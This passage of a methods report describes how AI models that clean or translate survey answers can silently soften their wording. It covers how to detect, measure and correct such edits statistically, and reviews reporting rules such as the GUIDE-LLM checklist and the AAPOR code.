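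In the other probe, the team plants features by writing pairs of answers that differ in one respect, for instance "the receptionist was slow" and "the receptionist was a lazy cow", or the same complaint in standard English and in dialect. To test strong opinions, the team can aim the same insult at politicians of the left and the right. If the model keeps the insult in 90 of 100 standard English answers and 70 of 100 dialect ones, the 20-point gap (95% confidence interval about 9 to 31) is direct evidence of differential error.

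Researchers should mix planted answers in with the real ones, run them all through the same pipeline, and remove the planted ones before the analysis. Even the number of texts in a request can change how much a model edits. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) had models correct the grammar of learners' sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 together.

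The team can test its classifier or model judge the same way, by softening some answers on purpose and checking how many it catches. Someone outside the team should write these test cases. Frias tried to fix the alarm system by also taking word overlap into account. The new version averaged 75% accuracy across faithful and damaged texts in one set, but only 53% on texts from a separate writing session, barely better than chance.

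Probes can only reveal habits that someone thought to test for, and they don't show how often such edits occur in the real corpus.

### How many pairs to read

Suppose the model changed the stance of 2% of answers. Each randomly chosen pair has a 98% chance of being fine, so the chance that a sample of n pairs contains no changed stance is:

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If 2% of answers had the wrong stance, the chance of finding none in 150 pairs would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. A team that reads 150 pairs and finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2%. A corpus of 10,000 answers could still contain nearly 200 with the wrong stance.

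| Share of texts changed | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Dividing 3 by the share of pairs that contain such an edit gives about the number of pairs needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that readers notice every change. If the share is 2% and readers notice only 70% of the changes, the chance of finding nothing in 150 pairs rises from 5% to 12%.

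A simple random sample is also a poor way to check a small group. Suppose 5% of respondents write in dialect, and the model changes the stance of a fifth of their answers but of no one else's. The overall rate is then 1%, and a random sample of 150 pairs would include none of the changed answers 22% of the time. If half of the 150 pairs came from dialect speakers, the sample would almost certainly include some.

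### Correcting the estimate

Once the team knows that edits have moved its scores, it may be able to correct for them without coding every source text. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap, unreliable measurements with a few trusted ones. For an average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. Applied to edited texts, it becomes:

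corrected average = average score of all transformed texts + average of (source score − transformed score) in the checked sample

Suppose the 10,000 transformed answers have an average hostility of 1.10 on the scale from 0 to 3. Coders then rate the source texts of 200 randomly chosen answers. Those answers average 1.42 in the source and 1.12 after transformation, a difference of 0.30. The corrected average is 1.10 + 0.30, or 1.40.

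The 95% margin of error has one part for the checked sample (n texts) and one for the whole corpus (N texts):

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the transformed scores / N)

If the standard deviation is 0.6 for the differences and 0.9 for the transformed scores, the margin is 0.085, which gives an interval from about 1.32 to 1.48. Without the correction, the interval would be much narrower but wrong, from 1.08 to 1.12.

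The team could also ignore the transformed texts and use only the 200 source scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the interval would run from 1.28 to 1.56. Coders would have to rate about 530 source texts instead of 200 to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

This gain depends on how closely the two scores track each other. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the basic formula can give a less precise estimate than the checked sample alone if the cheap scores are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the transformed scores by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 removes them, a weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as the checked sample alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered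 Inference* (2026) provides an R package for planning how many texts to check.

A single correction for the whole corpus doesn't fix a comparison between groups, because it adds the same amount to both. The team has to apply the formula within each group. If dialect speakers average 1.00 after transformation and need a correction of 0.40, while other respondents average 0.90 and need 0.10, the corrected gap is 0.40 instead of 0.10.

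### Correcting a regression

For analyses with several variables, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning. The team first trains a small statistical model to predict source scores from the transformed scores and anything else it knows, such as the respondent's group. It then gives each text a new score:

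new score = predicted score + (C / p) × (source score − predicted score)

C is 1 if coders checked the source text and 0 if they didn't, and p is the probability that the text would be chosen for checking. Suppose p is 0.02, the prediction is 2 and coders rate the source 3. The new score is 2 + (3 − 2) / 0.02, or 52, on a scale that ends at 3. A single score like this makes no sense, but the scores are right on average because each checked text stands in for about 50 like it. The regression then uses the new scores in place of the old ones.

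The probability p of checking an answer can differ between texts, so the team can check 10% of the dialect answers and 1% of the rest, as long as it records these probabilities. The small model must never predict scores for texts it was trained on, so the procedure splits the data into parts and rotates which part is held out of training.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on labels from 18 datasets. In a misinformation dataset, a language model labelled 78% of 500 texts correctly, but the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On toxicity, where the model labelled only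 57% of texts correctly, the correction still removed the bias but was hardly more precise than the expert labels alone (4.9 points compared with 5.0).

Nobody seems to have tested either method on silent edits. The formulas should still apply, because they require no assumption about how the score being corrected was produced.

### What the correction assumes

Both methods require a checked sample drawn at random, with known probabilities, from the corpus under study. A team that kept source texts only for respondents who agreed to archiving can't assume that the model changed the other respondents' answers in the same way.

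The source scores also have to be accurate. Coders must read the source text itself, and any errors they make will carry over into the corrected estimate. Answers that the model refused to process have no transformed score, so the team should code those separately, using the source text.

A less obvious mistake is to choose the cleaning prompt that does best on the checked answers and then use the same answers for the correction. The differences will then look smaller than they are in the rest of the corpus. Song and colleagues call the general problem "double-dipping" and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Lin advises refining prompts on one set of texts and confirming the result on another.

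Correcting for errors in model labels can also hide real effects. Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of reducing wrong conclusions from these labels. Statistical corrections, including the one by Egami and colleagues, brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%. The increase in missed effects is less serious than it looks, because some of the effects found without correction were significant only because the confidence intervals were too narrow. Still, 100 checked texts are unlikely to be enough for a team looking for a small difference.

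Correction is often unnecessary. If the measure is a word list or a classifier that works on the source texts, the team can run it on all 10,000 of them and use the cleaned versions only for reading. Correction is worthwhile when measuring the source texts is expensive, as with bilingual coders, or when only a few people may see the unedited interviews.

### Preventing edits in the first place

The easiest way to prevent unwanted edits is to give the model a narrower instruction. Karpo and Chernodub tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by comparing a plain request to fix errors with a stricter one that required minimal edits and banned paraphrasing. They measured precision, the share of a model's edits that matched those of human correctors, and recall, the share of the human corrections that the model made. The stricter request reduced overcorrection, but recall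 fell by 6 to 22 points. For most research that loss is acceptable, since a leftover spelling mistake rarely does as much harm as a changed opinion.

The best results came from combining strict rules, worked examples and several sentences per request. On a held-out test, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision from about 53% to 74%, and further prompt tuning raised it to 82%. Some of the remaining 18% of edits were probably legitimate alternatives. However, the human correctors were turning learners' English into standard English, so a model could achieve perfect precision on this test while replacing double negatives, which could ruin a study of dialect.

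The choice of model also affects how much unnecessary editing occurs, at least in code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to fix bugs and found that many changed far more of the program than necessary. One version of GPT-5.5 solved 82% of the problems, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

A stronger safeguard is to have the model return only a list of edits. A script then applies the list and copies everything else from the source, so no unlisted change can enter the text. Asking for a rewritten text with a list of changes attached doesn't guarantee this, because the list may be incomplete. The model may still propose replacing "crooks" with "dishonest", but the proposal is visible, and the script can reject any edit that isn't a known spelling correction.

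*Reviser* compared small rewriting models with small editing models trained on the same data. The difference was largest on items that asked for more neutral wording, where the rewriting model changed text it should have kept. On a 100-point scale that rewards both correct changes and correct copying, the larger rewriting model scored 57 on these items and the larger editing model scored 69. Returning the input unchanged also scored 69, so the editing model's advantage came largely from leaving text alone.

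Another approach is to run the task several times and keep only the edits that recur. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) used one model to generate eight corrections of each sentence in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. On web text with few errors, keeping only the edits that appeared in all eight raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 38% but lowered its recall from 62% to 33%.

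Voting across repeated runs filters out edits that a model makes occasionally, but not most of those it makes habitually. An edit that the model makes 30% of the time will almost never appear in all of eight independent runs, but one that it makes 95% of the time will do so about two times in three. If softening is habitual, most of it will remain after the vote.

Using several different models should remove more of these edits, because an edit would have to get past all of them. But the models' errors are correlated. In van Nuenen's experiment with personal stories, three companies' models all changed style in the same direction. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that an edit is neutral, though disagreement is useful for showing a human reader which passages to check.

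### When the source texts are gone

If nobody kept the source texts, paired comparison is impossible. Software that detects machine-written text can then give some clues, but it can't recover the missing words or show that an answer was originally angrier.

Most detectors are also built to judge whether a person or a machine wrote the whole text. *MixDetect* (2026) notes that conventional detectors can't measure how much of a human text a model has edited, and proposes a method that locates the edits word by word. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that scores computed from a language model's internal activity rose with the amount of AI editing. Tools like these could help a team decide which parts of an inherited corpus to distrust. But the team can't tell from the amount of editing whether a text has lost anything that matters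 to the study, since even light editing may remove its only insult.

Detectors estimate the share of machine-written text in a corpus more reliably than they classify single texts. Sourati and colleagues used a detector called Binoculars to track the monthly share of apparently AI-written texts among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. A rising share predicted a later fall in the variation of writing style for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is shaky because it relies on a 20-month delay in a series of only 83 months.

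To estimate a share this way, a team has to allow for the detector's mistakes:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 12% of answers, catches 70% of edited ones and wrongly flags 2% of unedited ones, the true share of edited answers is about 15%. Both error rates have to come from texts similar to those being checked, and they may differ between groups of writers.

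If the source texts are lost but the team knows which model and prompt produced the corpus, and the model is still available, it can run the same process on similar answers whose source texts survive and measure what changes. This gives an estimate of how the lost texts were probably changed, which is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of answers are alike.

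## What researchers are asked to report

Only the research team can make the checks described above, because readers of the published article rarely see the source texts. Readers depend on what the team chose or was required to report. Recent reporting rules mostly require researchers to disclose that a model processed their texts, and often which model, but rarely what it changed.

### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

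Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced the GUIDE-LLM checklist in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They developed it through a Delphi process, in which experts judge proposals in rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds.

Ten researchers drafted 29 items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item on a five-point scale from "strongly exclude" to "strongly include". The organisers then dropped an item on environmental impact and merged or reworded others, which left 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted on whether to include each item. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to pass, and 14 did.

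| Area | What researchers report | Votes to include |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What they used the model for | 97.5% |
| | How closely people supervised it | 73.8% |
| Model | Name and version, access, settings, customisation, memory (five items) | 78.8% to 100% |
| Prompts | Exact prompts | 98.8% |
| | System-wide instructions | 87.5% |
| Privacy | How they handled personal data | 75.0% |
| Validation | Whether and how people checked the output | 85.0% |
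| | What they did to the output afterwards | 77.5% |
| Reproducibility | Whether they shared their code | 85.0% |
| Competing interests | Funding and ties to AI companies | 72.5% |

The first item covers the uses this report is about, since its explanation in the *GUIDE-LLM* template lists transcription, translation and data cleaning as examples. A team that follows the checklist would disclose that a model cleaned its interviews, and give the exact version and prompt. This would already be a big improvement on "we cleaned the transcripts", because another researcher could run the same prompt on similar texts and see what changes.

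No item requires the source texts or a comparison of the texts before and after processing. The closest is the item on human validation, which covers who checked the output, how many people did so and how they chose what to check. But researchers could complete this item after an assistant read 100 cleaned transcripts without the originals, and that kind of reading is likely to miss silent edits. The item on what happens to the output afterwards concerns the researchers' own changes, such as removing badly formatted entries. The item on code mentions sharing logs, which might contain both versions of a text, but a team can satisfy it by sharing only a script.

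The first draft had an item on the kind of data the model received, such as raw text or transcripts. It scored fairly well in the first round, averaging 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the organisers merged it into the item on personal data. Researchers now report how they protected respondents' privacy, but not what state the answers were in when the model received them.

Another item concerned whether a model might behave differently across groups, languages or contexts in ways that could affect a study's conclusions, which is almost a definition of differential error. The item got 48 of 80 votes, six short of the number it needed, and is now optional. Feuerriegel and colleagues report that several experts had voted against items they considered valuable but too specific to certain kinds of study. That makes sense for a minimum list that must also cover simulated respondents and experiments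 with chatbots. But the item matters most for studies such as those that compare translated answers from two countries.

### Is cleaning a corpus "purely editorial"?

Feuerriegel and colleagues intend the checklist for studies in which the model is integral to the research design, and exempt "minor or purely editorial uses". A team that had a model fix the spelling in 10,000 survey answers could sincerely believe the exemption applies.

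The exemption probably doesn't cover data cleaning. The template names cleaning as a use to report, so the exemption presumably refers to things like polishing the article itself. The template isn't entirely consistent, though, since it also lists editing a paper as a use. Cleaning is also integral to the design in the ordinary sense, because every later result depends on the cleaned text.

The team also can't know whether its use of the model was minor until it has compared the two versions. If it skips the report because it assumes the use was minor, it is assuming something a reader would want to check.

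*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of models to collect, process or analyse data, but excludes proofreading, spell-checking and translation as peripheral tasks. Spell-checking an interview transcript could count as either data processing or a peripheral task. The paper also cites a 2026 policy of the Association for Computing Machinery that requires authors to disclose AI used in the research itself, but not AI used only to help with writing.

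Teams can apply all three rules by considering whose words the model changed. The exemption covers changes to the authors' own words, but the team should report any change to a participant's words, however small the task seemed.

### What published papers report

Researchers have often left out much more basic information. Desai and colleagues reviewed 27 papers that used models as measuring instruments and counted what the papers reported about those models. The papers came from five of the eight journals searched, and about half were in *PNAS*. The three sociology journals had none that qualified.

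| Reported | Papers (of 27) | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 26 | 48 |
| The prompt | 22 | 45 |
| Settings that control randomness | 11 | 26 |
| What happened to unusable answers | 10 | 21 |
| How they turned the model's reply into a number or category | 4 | 6 |

The first row makes the papers' reporting look better than it was, because some gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which has referred to many different models. The fourth row matters for silent edits because unusable answers include refusals. One paper discarded texts that set off a content filter, while another kept asking until the model returned a number. If models refuse some subjects more than others, as Im and colleagues found with hate speech, both choices could bias the results, and readers can't tell whether that happened if they don't know how refusals were handled.

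For 39 of the 50 tasks, researchers compared the model's measurements with other measurements of the same concept, but some of these comparisons used very little data. One used 50 posts from a corpus of 68,000. For six tasks, the researchers relied on human labels without reporting how well the coders agreed.

All 27 papers appeared before GUIDE-LLM, so these figures are a baseline for judging the checklist later. There seems to be no similar count for papers that used a model to translate or clean their texts. Reporting in those papers may well be worse, since researchers tend to describe their measures in more detail than their data preparation.

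Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that researchers disclose nine things: the model, any modifications to it, the prompts, any data used to train it further, its settings, the hardware, outside computing services, what is publicly available, and anything else needed for a replication. Most of these also appear in GUIDE-LLM, but the list has no entry for human checks of the output. It mentions preprocessing only in connection with training data and does not include a comparison of source and transformed texts.

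Their own results show why disclosure isn't enough. In one test, they used ten combinations of model and prompt to label tweets by members of the United States Congress as civil or uncivil, then estimated the difference between the parties. Based on the human labels, Republicans' tweets were less uncivil than Democrats', after controlling for chamber and gender. All ten sets of model labels gave the opposite result, and eight of those results were statistically significant. A team using any of the ten could have filled in all nine entries correctly and still reported the difference in the wrong direction. Correcting the estimates with a sample of human labels, using the method of Egami and colleagues, brought them within about 0.02 of the benchmark.

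Full disclosure would not protect a study either if a model had softened the insults in one party's tweets. Lin argues more generally that reporting checklists standardise what researchers disclose but do not establish what evidence a claim needs.

### Rules for survey research

In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Researchers who use AI to collect or process data must now disclose this when they release their results. They must describe the task, for which the code gives "cleaning data" as an example, and explain at which steps people checked the output and how. If they don't know, they must say so. They must also discuss any data they excluded or replaced.

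The code doesn't require members to report the prompt or the version of a model used for cleaning. Members are expected to give other researchers access to their datasets on request, with identifying details removed, although they may withhold the data for up to a year. The code doesn't specify whether the dataset must contain respondents' original answers, so a team could share 4,000 polished answers and believe it had complied.

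*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), includes the model version, the prompts and any known biases in a second list of "enhanced" disclosures. The task force urges journals to require these disclosures for publication.

They generally don't require researchers to disclose that a model helped draft a questionnaire or write the report, because readers can inspect both for themselves. By the same reasoning, using a model to clean or translate answers needs more disclosure than almost any other use, because readers see only the finished version.

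Rothschild and colleagues rate data cleaning as low risk, mainly because most survey data consists of structured fields such as ages and multiple-choice answers. They make an exception for open answers, where a model may overreach and remove valid nuance. They also describe a study in which GPT-4o corrected the spelling in about 50,000 open answers and found 85% to 90% of the errors that human reviewers had noted. This figure doesn't measure how many correct words the model changed, which is needed to assess the risk of silent edits.

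One of the task force's sample statements goes beyond what the task force's rules require. It describes a hypothetical study in which an AI system conducted and transcribed interviews. Researchers listened to the recordings of a random tenth of the interviews and checked the transcripts against them, but the statement doesn't include the number of errors they found.

ISO 20252, the standard for market, opinion and social research, now covers AI, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*, and more than 400 agencies are certified under it. The 2025 code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a research industry body, also addresses AI and synthetic data, as described in Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

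The Insights Association's *The Trust Conditions of AI-driven Research* describes an American industry code that requires researchers to tell clients about any use of AI that may put quality at risk, and to distinguish AI-generated data from human data. An answer translated by a model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the respondent supplied the content but the model wrote the words.

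New rules may also take time to reach authors. *Public Opinion Quarterly* requires every article to include an appendix with AAPOR's disclosures, but one version of its template, *AAPOR-Required Disclosure Elements*, follows the standards of June 2024, which predate the AI item. Future changes to the code may come faster, since AAPOR (2026) no longer reviews it on a fixed five-year cycle.

The UK Data Service's advice on anonymised interviews and Bucholtz's on transcripts come closer than the newer checklists to covering silent edits. A team that followed this advice when cleaning its texts would log changes, keep the originals and state its choices in print, giving readers much of the information the checklists leave out.

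### How much to ask for

People who write these rules disagree about how long they should be. Feuerriegel and colleagues take seriously the criticism that long checklists are a burden and encourage box-ticking, and their experts repeatedly pleaded for a short list. Rothschild and colleagues likewise say that "a few sentences" will satisfy their disclosure requirements.

A long form could also discourage teams from disclosing model use at all. A team that used a model for an hour to tidy some answers might prefer not to mention it, especially since nobody is likely to find out. A team that checks its translations and reports that 6% became milder may also look worse to a reviewer than one that never checked.

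Desai and colleagues want journals to require definitions, justifications and several kinds of validation. Baltes and colleagues aim for comprehensive coverage and manage the burden on authors by separating requirements from recommendations. They contrast this with guidelines for research on human-computer interaction, which take authors' time and page limits into account and call for reporting prompts only where they are central to a paper's claims.

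To show what happens when researchers share too little, they also cite a review of 85 papers about language models from two software engineering conferences. Of these, 18 used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 shared enough for anyone to run the study again, and none of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results.

The case for a short list is convincing for a universal minimum. But GUIDE-LLM has five items on the model and none on changes to the text. For a cleaned corpus, the share of answers whose meaning changed is surely more informative than whether the model had persistent memory.

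A short supplement that applies only when a model has rewritten participants' words would add no work for other researchers. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that particular fields may need such extensions. It would also take fairly little time. A script can count the changed answers in a cleaned corpus within minutes, and one person can compare 300 pairs of original and edited answers in five hours, at a minute a pair.

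### An example record

Suppose a team asks 4,000 people in Mexico about their local hospital and uses a model to translate the answers from Spanish into English. The team wants to know whether people who left school early are more hostile toward medical staff. A quarter of the respondents did not go to secondary school. Everything in the table's second column is invented, including the model.

| Entry | The team's record | Required by AAPOR's code? | On *GUIDE-LLM*'s main list? |
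|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translation of 4,000 open answers from Spanish into English | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | ExampleModel 4.2, release of 14 September 2026, used on 2 October 2026 | No | Yes |
| Prompt | "Translate this survey answer into English. Keep insults, swearing and doubts as strong as in the Spanish." | No | Yes |
| Refusals | The model refused 12 answers, and a bilingual researcher translated them | Probably | Yes |
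| Human check | Two bilingual readers compared 300 translations with their sources, 150 chosen at random from each schooling group | Yes | Yes |
| Share of texts changed | Milder than the source in about 6% of answers (95% confidence interval 3% to 9%), harsher in under 1% | No | No |
| Group differences | Milder in 12% of answers from people without secondary schooling and 4% of the others | No | Optional |
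| Effect on the result | The gap in hostility between the groups is 0.10 points in the translations and 0.23 after correction | No | No |
| Access to source texts | Approved researchers can read the Spanish answers, linked to their translations, at a data archive | Unclear | No |

The share of texts changed needs a small calculation. The readers checked equal numbers from both groups, but only a quarter of all respondents lacked secondary schooling, so the team has to weight the two rates:

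0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%

If it had simply pooled the 300 pairs, it would have reported 8%.

For a translation, "changed" has to mean a change in strength or meaning. If the team had only corrected spelling, it could also report the share of answers with any change and list the most common replacements.

The "yes" entries for the human check require less than they seem to, because both sets of rules would also accept a check in which the readers saw only the English. The archive entry reflects the privacy limits on publishing interviews. A team that can't share its source texts even under controlled access should explain why.

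The whole record fits in an appendix. If the methods section has room for only one line of it, the group difference is probably the one to include. Readers might reasonably not worry that translation made 6% of answers milder, but if they learn that it did so three times as often in one group as in another, they will know not to trust an uncorrected comparison of the two groups.
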